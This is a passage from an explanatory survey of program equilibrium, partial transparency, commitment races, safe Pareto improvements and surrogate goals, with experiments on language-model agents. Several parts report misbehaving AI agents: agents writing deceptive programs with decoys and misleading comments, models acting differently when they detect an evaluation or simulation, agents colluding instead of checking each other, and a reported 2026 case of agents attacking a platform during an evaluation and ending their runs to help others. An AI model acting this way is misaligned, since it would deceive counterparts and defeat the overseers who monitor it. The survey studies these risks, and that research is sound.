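The solution depends on B's program controlling everything that B does afterwards. If B's owner can read the proof and override the program, A has revealed its secret without getting anything in return and can't take it back.

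### Whether neural networks can play program games

The most capable AI systems are neural networks, and a reader can learn little about what they will do from their weights. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, argue that feeding the weights of one network into another would also take far too much computation. They add that program equilibrium has remained largely theoretical and disconnected from modern machine learning. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large network.

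Cooper and colleagues see this as a reason to use simulation, because a program can run a network without understanding it. This seems right, but running a large model 19 times for one decision could be expensive, and its developer would have to let others run it. The simulated model must also be unable to distinguish a simulation from the real game. This is easy to ensure for a short program that receives only a text, but much harder for an agent that can check the time or search the internet, since it might cooperate only when it detects a simulation.

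Critch and colleagues argue that their proof-based results depend on a few general abilities rather than on formal logic as such. An agent must be able to represent numbers and computations, derive some beliefs from others, and reason about how it derives beliefs and what resources that takes. They consider these abilities features of general intelligence, so they see "some reason to expect" that highly general reasoners will behave in similar ways.

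They also show that cooperation doesn't require certainty about the other program. Suppose each program cooperates 95% of the time if it can prove that the other cooperates at least 95% of the time. Two such programs both cooperate in at least 90% of cases. But each program needs a proof about how likely the other is to cooperate, and nobody knows how to obtain one for a large network.

Critch and colleagues add that ordinary game theory has a similar problem. To reach a Nash equilibrium in a game played only once, each player must somehow know what the others will do. Players who understand each other that well can often reveal binding commitments too. This is a fair reply to anyone who accepts Nash equilibrium but dismisses program equilibrium as unrealistic. However, predicting what an agent will do in one situation takes much less information than predicting how it would respond to every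 program it might meet.

A more practical answer is to let networks write the programs. In Lin and colleagues' method, a language model writes an agent's strategy as ordinary source code, then reads the other agent's code and revises its own in response. The code chooses the actions, so the other agent doesn't need to understand the network that wrote the code. Lin and colleagues report that this works in several simple coordination games and in a grid world where agents must collect food together.

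A language model's reading of a program is only approximate, though, without the guarantees of a proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* that language models in program games developed both deceptive and cooperative strategies. A model that misreads a deceptive program could cooperate with an opponent that defects, which FairBot's proof rules out.

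## Experiments with fully and partly visible programs

Most real agents reveal something about themselves to each other, but not their complete text. A company may let others send test questions to its agent without revealing the weights, or two agents may know only that they run on models from the same family. Duclaux and colleagues modelled these intermediate cases and measured how much a set of simple programs must see of each other before they cooperate. Other researchers have asked language models to write and read programs, or have shown a model its opponent's rule and measured how much the model gained from seeing it.

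### What a partial view consists of

In Duclaux and colleagues' model, both players choose from a known list of programs. Instead of the opponent's text, each program receives a belief, which gives a probability for each program on the list. A transparency map is the rule that turns the opponent's program into this belief. If the map puts all the probability on the program the opponent submitted, the players are in an ordinary program game. If it produces the same belief whatever the opponent submits, it reveals nothing about the opponent's choice.

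Each program also has a caution parameter between 0 and 1. The program works out which candidates it would cooperate with if it were sure of facing them, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total reaches the caution parameter. Suppose a FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will, assigns a probability of 0.6 to another FairBot, 0.25 to an unconditional cooperator and 0.15 to an unconditional defector. It would cooperate with the first two, whose probabilities total 0.85, so it cooperates at caution 0.8 and defects at caution 0.9. When it cooperates, it lacks the full protection of a proof, because its opponent may be the defector.

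The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the map removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. At a level of 0.48, the map removes 1.44 bits on average and leaves 1.56, which is about the uncertainty among three equally likely programs.

### Changes that the other side cannot detect

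A partial view may show a great deal about a program and still be useless. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always change what its program does without changing what the opponent sees. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive and any action, some other program must take that action and look the same to the opponent.

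They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. Suppose two programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and A replaces its program with one that defects but looks the same to B's program. B's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and A gains. The two original programs were therefore not in equilibrium. The seller who announced one cost figure and privately gave her agent another had the same opportunity to deviate undetected.

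The proof works for each player separately, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma one player who can make undetectable changes is enough to rule out cooperation. If only A can make such changes, A must defect in every pure equilibrium. B can always secure at least the mutual-defection payoff by defecting, so B defects too. A is therefore worse off for being opaque, even if it can read B perfectly.

Duclaux and colleagues illustrate the result with black-box testing. If B can observe only how A's program responds to a set of test inputs, A can change the response to every other input without being caught. Tests can deter this only if the program cannot distinguish them from the real interaction. AI developers have the same problem when a model detects an evaluation and behaves differently.

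Noise alone does less damage here than it did to Bagwell's leader, because a program's response to a belief is fixed in advance. If A switches to a defecting program and B's belief shifts far enough, B's program defects, no matter how sure B's owner was that A would cooperate.

### The eight-program experiment

Duclaux and colleagues tested their model on a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. The list contains eight programs.

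| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | Always |
| **DefectBot** | Never |
| **TitForTatBot** | If the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot |
| **DBot** | If the opponent would defect against DefectBot |
| **OBot** | If the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| **EBot** | If the opponent would defect against DefectBot, and would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent |
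| **DupocBot** | If it finds a short enough proof that the opponent will cooperate |
| **CupodBot** | Unless it finds a short enough proof that the opponent will defect |

DupocBot, a FairBot with a limit on the length of its proofs, is essential for stable cooperation under full transparency. DefectBot can exploit a population of CooperateBots. OBot can exploit a population of TitForTatBots, because OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which leads TitForTatBot to cooperate with OBot. By contrast, no program earns more against DupocBot than another DupocBot does. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9.

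Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics to see which outcome a population would reach. This method matches programs at random and increases a program's share of the population whenever it earns more than average. Under full transparency, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside DupocBot.

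The researchers varied transparency using two kinds of signal. The behavioural signal makes programs look alike if they act alike against the eight listed programs, and the syntactic signal does so if their code has a similar structure. The table shows the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
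| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the behavioural signal and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency level of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reached it. For each threshold in the table, all populations reached full cooperation at or above it and none did below it. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow bands of low transparency, where they cycled and mutual cooperation averaged about 20%. Programs that require certainty need full transparency to cooperate, while programs with a caution of 0.5 can cooperate at a level of 0.14, where the remaining uncertainty is about the same as if six of the eight programs were still equally likely.

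The sudden switch is probably weak evidence about real systems. A program changes its action only when a total crosses the caution parameter, and all the programs in a run share that parameter, so the game can change only in jumps.

The partial view also hides less than the transparency level suggests. Each program receives the whole list of probabilities, and under both signals the opponent's real program always has the highest one. A program could therefore identify its opponent by picking the likeliest candidate, even at a transparency level of 0.01. Every change of program alters the belief, so deviations are detectable. Cooperation fails at low transparency in this experiment because the programs add up probabilities and ignore the other information in the belief. A stricter test would give each program a single noisy observation, which it could not decode this way.

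### How far the thresholds depend on the set-up

Under full transparency, Duclaux and colleagues repeated their eight-program analysis with lists of seven, ten and twelve programs. The share of populations that reached full cooperation stayed at 100% with seven and twelve programs but fell to 97.5% with ten. The ten-program list added two "trolls", each of which cooperates with everyone except one named program. One troll cooperates with DefectBot but defects against DupocBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. These results are reassuring, but all four lists include DupocBot, and the partial-transparency thresholds come only from the eight-program list.

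The results also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot, which it does after searching for a proof that DefectBot will cooperate and finding none. To prove that DBot will cooperate, DupocBot has to prove that this search fails, and that proof must fit within the same length limit as the search. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. The same uncertainty affects DupocBot's encounter with EBot.

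The main results assume that the proof does not fit, so DupocBot defects and collects 3 in both encounters. If the proof does fit, both encounters end in mutual cooperation. Under full transparency, 95.9% of populations then reach full cooperation, and the rest are still defecting when the simulation stops. Results change more under partial transparency. Full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in separate bands of low transparency. Duclaux and colleagues therefore do not claim a single threshold in that case. They also leave open whether more transparency always allows at least as much cooperation in theory, because it changes what programs do as well as what they can detect.

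More cooperation may be bad for people when the agents are supposed to check one another's work. If each agent is tempted to report the other but both prefer that neither does, "cooperation" means that both keep quiet. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in 2026, and that some of them ended their own runs to get information for others. They suggest that designers should control what agents can learn about each other.

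Preventing collusion by limiting transparency could be difficult. At a caution of 0.5, a designer would have to keep transparency below 0.14 or even 0.07. The designer may also not know how cautious the agents are, and two agents built on the same model may already know a lot about each other.

### Seeing only how alike two programs are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study a much simpler kind of partial view. According to Duclaux and colleagues, each program sees nothing about its opponent except a number that measures how similar the two programs are, and uses that number to choose its action, possibly at random.

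To see how this can support cooperation, suppose a device compares the two programs and sends both the same signal, either "alike" or "different". For two copies of a program, it sends "alike" 95% of the time. Each player submits a program that cooperates after "alike" and defects after "different". With the payoffs from the eight-program experiment, each gets 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 on average. If one player instead submits an unconditional defector, and the device still sends "alike" 10% of the time, that player averages 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Submitting the conditional cooperator is better as long as the device sends "alike" for the defector less than about 63% of the time.

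This is less strict than Tennenholtz's test, which requires identical text. But the device has to measure the right kind of similarity. If it compares texts, a player can change one word of the shared program so that it defects when the device reports "alike". The texts are still almost identical, so the device reports "alike" about 95% of the time, and the player gets 2.85. Because the change is practically undetectable, cooperation collapses. Two copies of one language model raise the same problem if their operators can give them different private instructions, because the copies may then behave differently despite having identical weights.

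A measure of similarity also cannot identify a cooperative program of a different design. Oesterheld's simulation-based program and FairBot would cooperate if they could read each other, but their code has little in common.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether a language model could write programs that cooperate on the basis of similarity. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, wrote the two players' programs independently for a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for 20 rounds. Its instructions suggested searching the opponent's code for patterns, such as whether it returned "cooperate" more often than "defect". Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After rounds in which both cooperated, both cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

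These numbers don't show that similarity caused the cooperation. The instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat if the analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that ignored each other's code and followed this advice would cooperate in every round. Separating the two explanations would require a version of the experiment with the code hidden.

### Language models that read and write programs

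Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested how well language models could predict what a program would do. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked the models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. They checked the answers by running the programs. In a second version of the test, they removed comments and class names from the code, and in a third they also scrambled the other names.

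| Model | Original code | No comments or class names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| **DeepSeek-V3, reasoning first** | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| **GPT-4.1, reasoning first** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| **Mistral Small, reasoning first** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| **Mistral Small, answering at once** | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

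The best models did almost as well with scrambled names, which suggests that they followed the logic of the code and did not just recognise famous strategies. They were less accurate when a program made random choices.

An accuracy of 88% could be enough to support cooperation, though it is far from a proof. Suppose A cooperates whenever a model predicts, with this accuracy, that B's program will cooperate. With the payoffs from the eight-program experiment, B averages 0.88 × 2 − 0.12 × 1 = 1.64 if its program cooperates and 0.12 × 3 = 0.36 if it defects. B does better by cooperating as long as the accuracy is above two-thirds. However, the strategies in the test were not designed to fool a model reading them, so the average accuracy does not protect A against a program that is designed to do so. The test was also easier than A's task, because the model only had to predict play against an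 opponent that always cooperates and never reads the other program.

The main experiment used Kimi K2, another open-weight model, to write programs for two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

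Each run lasted ten stages. At each stage, the model saw the opponent's previous program and the history of play, then wrote a plan and a program. This program could read the opponent's current code while it played. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to mislead the opponent where this would help.

GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classified each new program by how it responded to the opponent's previous one. It judged only 9.9% of the new programs to be unconnected to the opponent's. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation. The deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit the opponent and were the only ones to regularly write programs meant to mislead. But they did not do much better than their opponents, and they exploited the cooperative agents only moderately.

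Under replicator dynamics, agents that simply maximised their score took over the whole population in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the starting shares determined which type survived.

One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to predict its opponent's next move while making its code look like a simple rule. It planned to use a decoy function, harmless names and misleading comments. The program it submitted has neither the decoy nor the comments, and it openly predicts the opponent's move. This may be because the model had a separate instruction to write code without comments. Either way, an agent that intends to deceive may reveal its strategy if it has to publish a working program.

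The programs examined each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which need only a record of past moves. Repeated play apparently provided much of the support for cooperation that visible code provides in a one-shot game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not run a version with hidden code, so it is unclear how much visibility contributed to cooperation.

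### What it is worth to see the opponent's program

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) compares visible and hidden programs. Its system generates new two-player, zero-sum betting games with private cards, so models cannot have memorised the solutions. Three language models wrote complete strategies for 20 of these games as programs. Other models then played the same deals against these programs with and without a step-by-step description of the opponent's strategy added to the rules.

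Seeing the program raised a model's margin by 0.72 chips a game (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30). The margin is the model's winnings minus the opponent's, so it changes by two for every chip that changes hands. For comparison, 0.27 chips separated the first and sixth of the twelve models in the main tournament, and about 3.3 separated the first and last.

| Model | Gain from seeing the program | 95% interval | Efficiency, hidden | Efficiency, visible |
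|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | +0.87 | 0.27 to 1.53 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | +0.90 | −0.23 to 2.08 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | +0.45 | −0.55 to 1.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Shadarevian and colleagues measured efficiency on five games that they could solve exactly. A score of 0 means the worst possible response to the program and 1 means the best. The values above 1 are within sampling error. The two stronger models moved close to the best response when they could see the program. Llama, an older and much weaker model, did not improve on these games. This suggests that a disclosed rule influences an agent only if the agent can work out how to respond. But across all the games, the researchers found no clear evidence that disclosure helped strong models more than weak ones. Only GPT-5.4's gain was statistically significant on its own.

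In a zero-sum game, anything a player gains by reading its opponent's rule is the opponent's loss. The programs in this experiment had weaknesses, unlike an optimal patrol schedule, and publishing the programs made those weaknesses easier to exploit. An operator therefore has a reason to keep its agent's rule private if it is unsure how good the rule is and the other side's interests are directly opposed to its own.

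The gain might be smaller over many games. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier ones, so they had little chance to learn a hidden strategy by observing it.

### From small programs to large models

The models in the betting experiment could trust the description completely, because it matched the program that the game engine ran. The experiment therefore shows that a large model can make good use of a reliable, readable rule, but not that it can learn another large model's rule from its weights or from a few conversations. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner avoided this difficulty by having the models submit ordinary code, and they acknowledge that assuming perfect visibility may overstate what agents would know outside an experiment.

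Beliefs about the programs in Duclaux and colleagues' experiments are also much easier to form than beliefs about real agents. Each program has a list of all eight candidates and how each one behaves, whereas nobody can list all the ways a large model might act. Duclaux and colleagues hope that interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, will identify features of a model that others can use to predict it. Until then, the figures 0.14 and 0.48 have no clear counterpart for a language model.

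The theorem about undetectable deviations is easier to apply because it does not depend on the eight programs. Suppose two companies each know which model the other's agent uses but cannot see its private instructions. If those instructions can make the agent do anything, knowing the model does not support cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because either company can switch its agent to defection without the other noticing. Knowing the model becomes useful if its training prevents some of these switches, for example by making it refuse to break an agreement even when its operator tells it to. The other company would then need evidence about what the operator cannot make the model do, which tests of the model's usual behaviour do not provide.

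## Bargainers who race to commit first

In a program game, the players submit their programs at the same time, so neither gains by hurrying. In other settings, agents can often choose when to commit. Each agent then has a reason to commit first if the other side will see the commitment and adjust to it. If both hurry, their commitments may conflict.

### Two agents divide 10

Two agents, A and B, divide 10 between them. Each can commit to taking 7, or stay uncommitted and adjust to what the other has done. A's payoff is listed first.

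| | B binds itself | B stays open |
|---|---|---|
| **A binds itself** | 0, 0 | 7, 3 |
| **A stays open** | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

If A binds itself first and B sees this, B does best to stay uncommitted and take 3. But if neither agent learns of the other's commitment in time, both may bind themselves. They then demand 14 in total and get nothing.

When the agents choose at the same time, there are two equilibria in pure strategies. One agent binds itself and the other stays open, but the game doesn't determine which agent gets the 7. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each agent binds itself with probability *p*. Binding gives an agent 7(1 − *p*) on average, and staying open gives it 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* = 0.4. Each agent then gets 4.2 on average, and 16% of the time both bind themselves and get nothing.

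Both agents would do better if commitments were invisible. An open agent couldn't adjust to a commitment it couldn't see and would presumably ask for 5, so an agent bound to take 7 would get nothing whether the other was open or bound. Neither would bind itself, and each would get 5.

Greedier commitments make matters worse. If a bound agent takes *d* instead of 7, the same calculation gives *p* = (*d* − 5)/5.

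| A bound agent takes | Chance that each agent binds itself | Chance that both get nothing | Each agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |

### Committing before thinking

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that advanced AI systems could fall into this trap. The argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. Such an agent threatens others when it expects them to give in, and it gives in to credible threats itself unless it has a reputation to protect. In the division of 10, it accepts 3 from an opponent bound to take 7, even if the opponent committed only because it expected the agent to accept.

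Whether an agent is first depends on what it knows when it commits, and only indirectly on the time. If B studies A and learns that A has bound itself to take 7, B's best reply is to accept 3. B might have done better by binding itself before it knew anything about A. Agents therefore have a reason to commit while they are still ignorant, although all of them would benefit if everyone learned more first. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players gain by letting a pot of money grow, but each wants to take it just before the other does.

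In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other objects to any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose A and B divide 10 units, and B has no use for more than 4. The Nash solution gives A 6 and B 4, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 7.14 and B about 2.86. If each commits to the solution that favours it, their claims total about 11.14 units, and each regards the other's claim as bullying.

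Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems may commit before they are wise enough to foresee the consequences, because committing early gives them the most influence. Human society has fairly few threats and damaging fights, but an AI system can adopt a lasting commitment by changing its code, and others may find such a commitment easier to believe and harder to retaliate against. Kokotajlo presents all this tentatively and is not certain that it is a big problem.

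### Refusing to reward early commitments

An agent can remove the reward for committing early by sometimes rejecting a greedy demand, even though rejecting it hurts both sides. Suppose B thinks an even split is fair and discloses that it accepts a demand for 7 only 70% of the time. If A commits to demanding 7, it expects 4.9, which is less than the 5 it would get without committing. If A sees B's rule before committing, it has no reason to commit.

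If A has already committed, however, B expects only 2.1 under this rule, compared with 3 if it always accepted. B's rule is therefore also a commitment, and it deters A only if A can see it before committing. The rule also depends on B's view of what is fair, and A may sincerely believe that 7 is its fair share. Random refusal limits the damage from such a disagreement, because A and B still reach a deal 70% of the time, whereas they would never reach one if B always refused. People who have debated Kokotajlo's argument disagree about whether advanced agents would converge on such rules.

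Conditional commitments can also prevent some clashes. Suppose each agent binds itself to take 7 from an open opponent but only 5 from an opponent with the same rule. Two such agents split the 10 evenly. But each still needs a response to an opponent that has bound itself to take 7 unconditionally. If the agent yields, it gets 3 and the opponent gets 7, and if it holds out, both get nothing.

Another possibility is a mandatory waiting period, during which commitments are public but not yet binding. Two agents that both announced 7 would see that their commitments conflict and could withdraw. But each would still prefer the other to withdraw, and the procedure fails if an agent can bind itself elsewhere.

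### Refusing to look

An agent can also protect itself from a demand by making sure it never sees the demand. In the division of 10, A can't make B settle for 3 by committing to take 7 if A knows that B won't see the commitment.

In an experiment by Poulsen and Roos, A and B bargained over 100 points, and in three of the four versions B could refuse to look at A's demand. A could see whether B had refused in one of these versions but not in another, and in the third B decided after A had made the demand. In the fourth version, B always saw the demand. The 254 participants, students at the University of Copenhagen, kept the same role for 15 rounds and got a new random partner each round.

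| | A's average demand | A's earnings | B's earnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A knows that B isn't looking** | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 | 92.4 |
| **A knows that B has chosen to look** | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 | 77.1 |
| **A doesn't know, B isn't looking** | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 | 45.2 |
| **A doesn't know, B is looking** | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 80.3 |
| **B always looks** | 60.2 | 48.9 | 34.6 | 83.5 |

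When A knew that B wasn't looking, A demanded exactly 50 in 343 of 382 cases, and B demanded 50 in 337. A earned no less than when B had chosen to look. When B was looking, A asked for more, but B often rejected large demands by asking for more than was left. In the version where B always looked, about 22% of B players rejected a demand of 65 this way, and 70% rejected a demand of 80. When B refused to look and A didn't know, both players were worse off because A still asked for about 60 while B asked for 49. B players chose whether to look, so some of the differences may reflect the kind of player who made each choice.

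B players learned only gradually to refuse to look, and were more likely to refuse if doing so had paid well before. When looking was the right choice, most B players made it from the start. In an earlier version of the study, *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, Poulsen (2007) attributes this difference to players having to unlearn a belief that information is always good. Poulsen and Roos add that such moves may be harder to learn in more complex games. They cite a market experiment in which many players waited to see their rival's choice even though moving early was always better.

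An operator could keep a software agent from seeing the other side's messages until the agent has submitted its offer. The operator would have to prove it was doing this, and the agent might miss information that could have helped both sides.

Agents that can predict each other would also have to avoid thinking about what the other will demand. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist pressure from others by not simulating them until it had made its own commitment. An update four days later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and kept only the weaker claim that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

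### Reducing the damage without changing the demands

Another approach is to make clashes between demands less harmful when they occur. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider owners who send delegates to play a game for them. By default, each owner would tell the delegate to do its best. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the owners can jointly change these instructions so that each is certain to do at least as well as before, however the delegates would have played. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, after the economists' term "Pareto improvement" for a change that benefits someone and harms nobody. The new instructions can rule out some actions and tell the delegates to value outcomes differently from their owners.

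Suppose two delegates play the division of 10, and a clash leads to a fight that destroys everything. The owners agree to replace the fight with a settlement that leaves each of them with 2, but tell their delegates to keep treating a clash as worth 0. The delegates face the same payoffs as before, so they should play as before, each binding itself 40% of the time. Each owner's expected payoff rises from 4.2 to 4.52. The improvement is safe because, however often the delegates clash, each owner gets 2 instead of 0 when they do, and nothing else changes.

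The instruction to treat a clash as worth 0 is essential. If both delegates valued a clash at 2, they would be more willing to risk one. In the mixed equilibrium, each would bind itself two-thirds of the time, 44% of negotiations would end in a clash, and each owner would expect 3.67, which is less than when a clash destroyed everything.

Each owner therefore has to see the other's instructions and know that they are binding. Suppose A's owner secretly tells her delegate to value a clash at 2, while B's delegate still binds itself 40% of the time. Her delegate expects 5 from binding itself and 4.2 from staying open, so it always binds. Her expected payoff rises from 4.52 to 5, while B's owner expects only 2.6, down from the 4.2 he would have had without the agreement. Both owners also need to know that the settlement will replace the fight.

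*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies agreements that require less visibility, namely promises that the other side can check by observing the game. One example is disarmament, a promise not to use certain actions. If A's delegate uses a weapon that A's owner promised to give up, B can see the breach. How a delegate values a clash would be much harder to check this way, because a delegate with either value might bind itself.

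Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that proofs of safe Pareto improvements usually rely on assumptions about how delegates play, for instance that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers a related problem, in which someone must choose a game for a group of agents without knowing which equilibrium they would reach.

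### Programs that renegotiate

The owners in the example coordinate their instructions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé of the Center on Long-Term Risk in London, examines whether players who maximise their own expected payoffs would adopt such improvements independently. The paper considers programs that can renegotiate. Such a program first makes its usual demand. If the demands clash and the other program can also renegotiate, both propose better outcomes and carry one out if their proposals match. Against a program that cannot renegotiate, it behaves as it would have without this ability.

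They show that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use renegotiation. Each player can also guarantee itself at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player could do better without hurting the other. In the division of 10, the efficient outcomes give the agents 7 and 3, 3 and 7, or 5 each, so each agent would get at least 3 even in a clash, which is no worse than giving in completely.

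This protection might encourage agents to demand more. If a clash gives each agent exactly 3, an agent never earns less by binding itself than by staying open, and it earns more when the other stays open. Both agents may therefore always bind themselves and get 3 each, less than the 4.2 they would expect without renegotiation. Before agreeing to renegotiate, an agent may want evidence that the other would have made the same demand without this protection.

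### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the owner cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to herself.

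Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300, the advertising would cost him $500, and his agent gives in to either threat 40% of the time. If Alice threatens to advertise, Bob's expected loss is 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 500, or $420. If she threatens to burn her money, his expected loss is $120, because he loses nothing when his agent refuses. Alice is no worse off making the second threat, whereas she would be worse off if Bob committed never to give in.

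But Alice will switch to the harmless threat only if she believes that it works as well as the other. Once she has threatened to burn her own money, Bob would like his agent to ignore her, so she needs to know that the agent treats both threats alike and that Bob can't overrule it. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to the advertising threat. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that if Alice ignored the surrogate goal anyway, this adjustment could make the agent respond badly to the advertising threat.

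The surrogate goal should also be as unrelated as possible to the original goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* notes that if an agent's surrogate goal is to prevent murder, a death threat targets both the surrogate goal and the original goals. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds that the two sides may not know how attractive each kind of threat is. If burning money costs Alice more than Bob realises, she may keep threatening him with advertising.

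### A test on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language-model agents could treat the two kinds of threat alike. They used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the money-burning version, it threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost. They sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. A perfect surrogate goal would make the model give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

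The simplest method was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on examples of the desired answers. A third method used a program to call the model in three separate steps. The model first checked whether the text contained a surrogate threat, then translated any such threat into an ordinary one, and finally responded to the translation. The input to the last step didn't mention surrogate goals, so the model couldn't refuse on the grounds that the original threat was harmless. In another version of this method, the researchers fine-tuned the model for the translation step.

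Fine-tuning and a three-step method worked about equally well, and both did much better than a simple prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, because it leaves a text unchanged if it detects no surrogate threat. The researchers tested for side effects with ordinary tests of ability and 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could prevent money from burning but no threat was involved. Fine-tuning and the simple prompt had strong undesirable effects on some tests and models.

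The models' willingness to give in depended partly on their instructions. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues changed the prompts to get more varied and sensible behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would do. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, describes plans for a different kind of test, which would look for model behaviour and reasoning that could rule out safe Pareto improvements.

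The 2026 experiment tested whether a model can follow a surrogate goal. No agent played Alice, so it did not test whether a threatener would believe in the goal and choose the harmless threat. The three-step method might make the surrogate goal easier to believe in, because Alice could read the program that passes text between the steps. She would still need assurance that Bob runs that program, and evidence that the model detects and translates her threats correctly.

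## Language-model agents that announce what they will do

An announcement is the easiest thing for a language-model agent to offer, since it only has to write a message. Everyone can read the announcement, but nothing makes the agent keep it. A secret instruction, by contrast, can bind an agent without anyone else knowing.

### When an announcement should matter

Farrell and Rabin's two tests for cheap talk give opposite answers in two games that groups of five language-model agents played in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

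In Weakest Link, each of five agents chooses an effort from 0 to 5. It earns three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own. If all choose 5, each earns 5, and if all choose 0, each earns nothing. An agent that says "I will choose 5" wants to follow through if the others believe it. An agent that secretly intends to choose 0 earns 0 whatever the others do, so it has no reason to mislead them. The announcement is therefore credible even though nothing enforces it.

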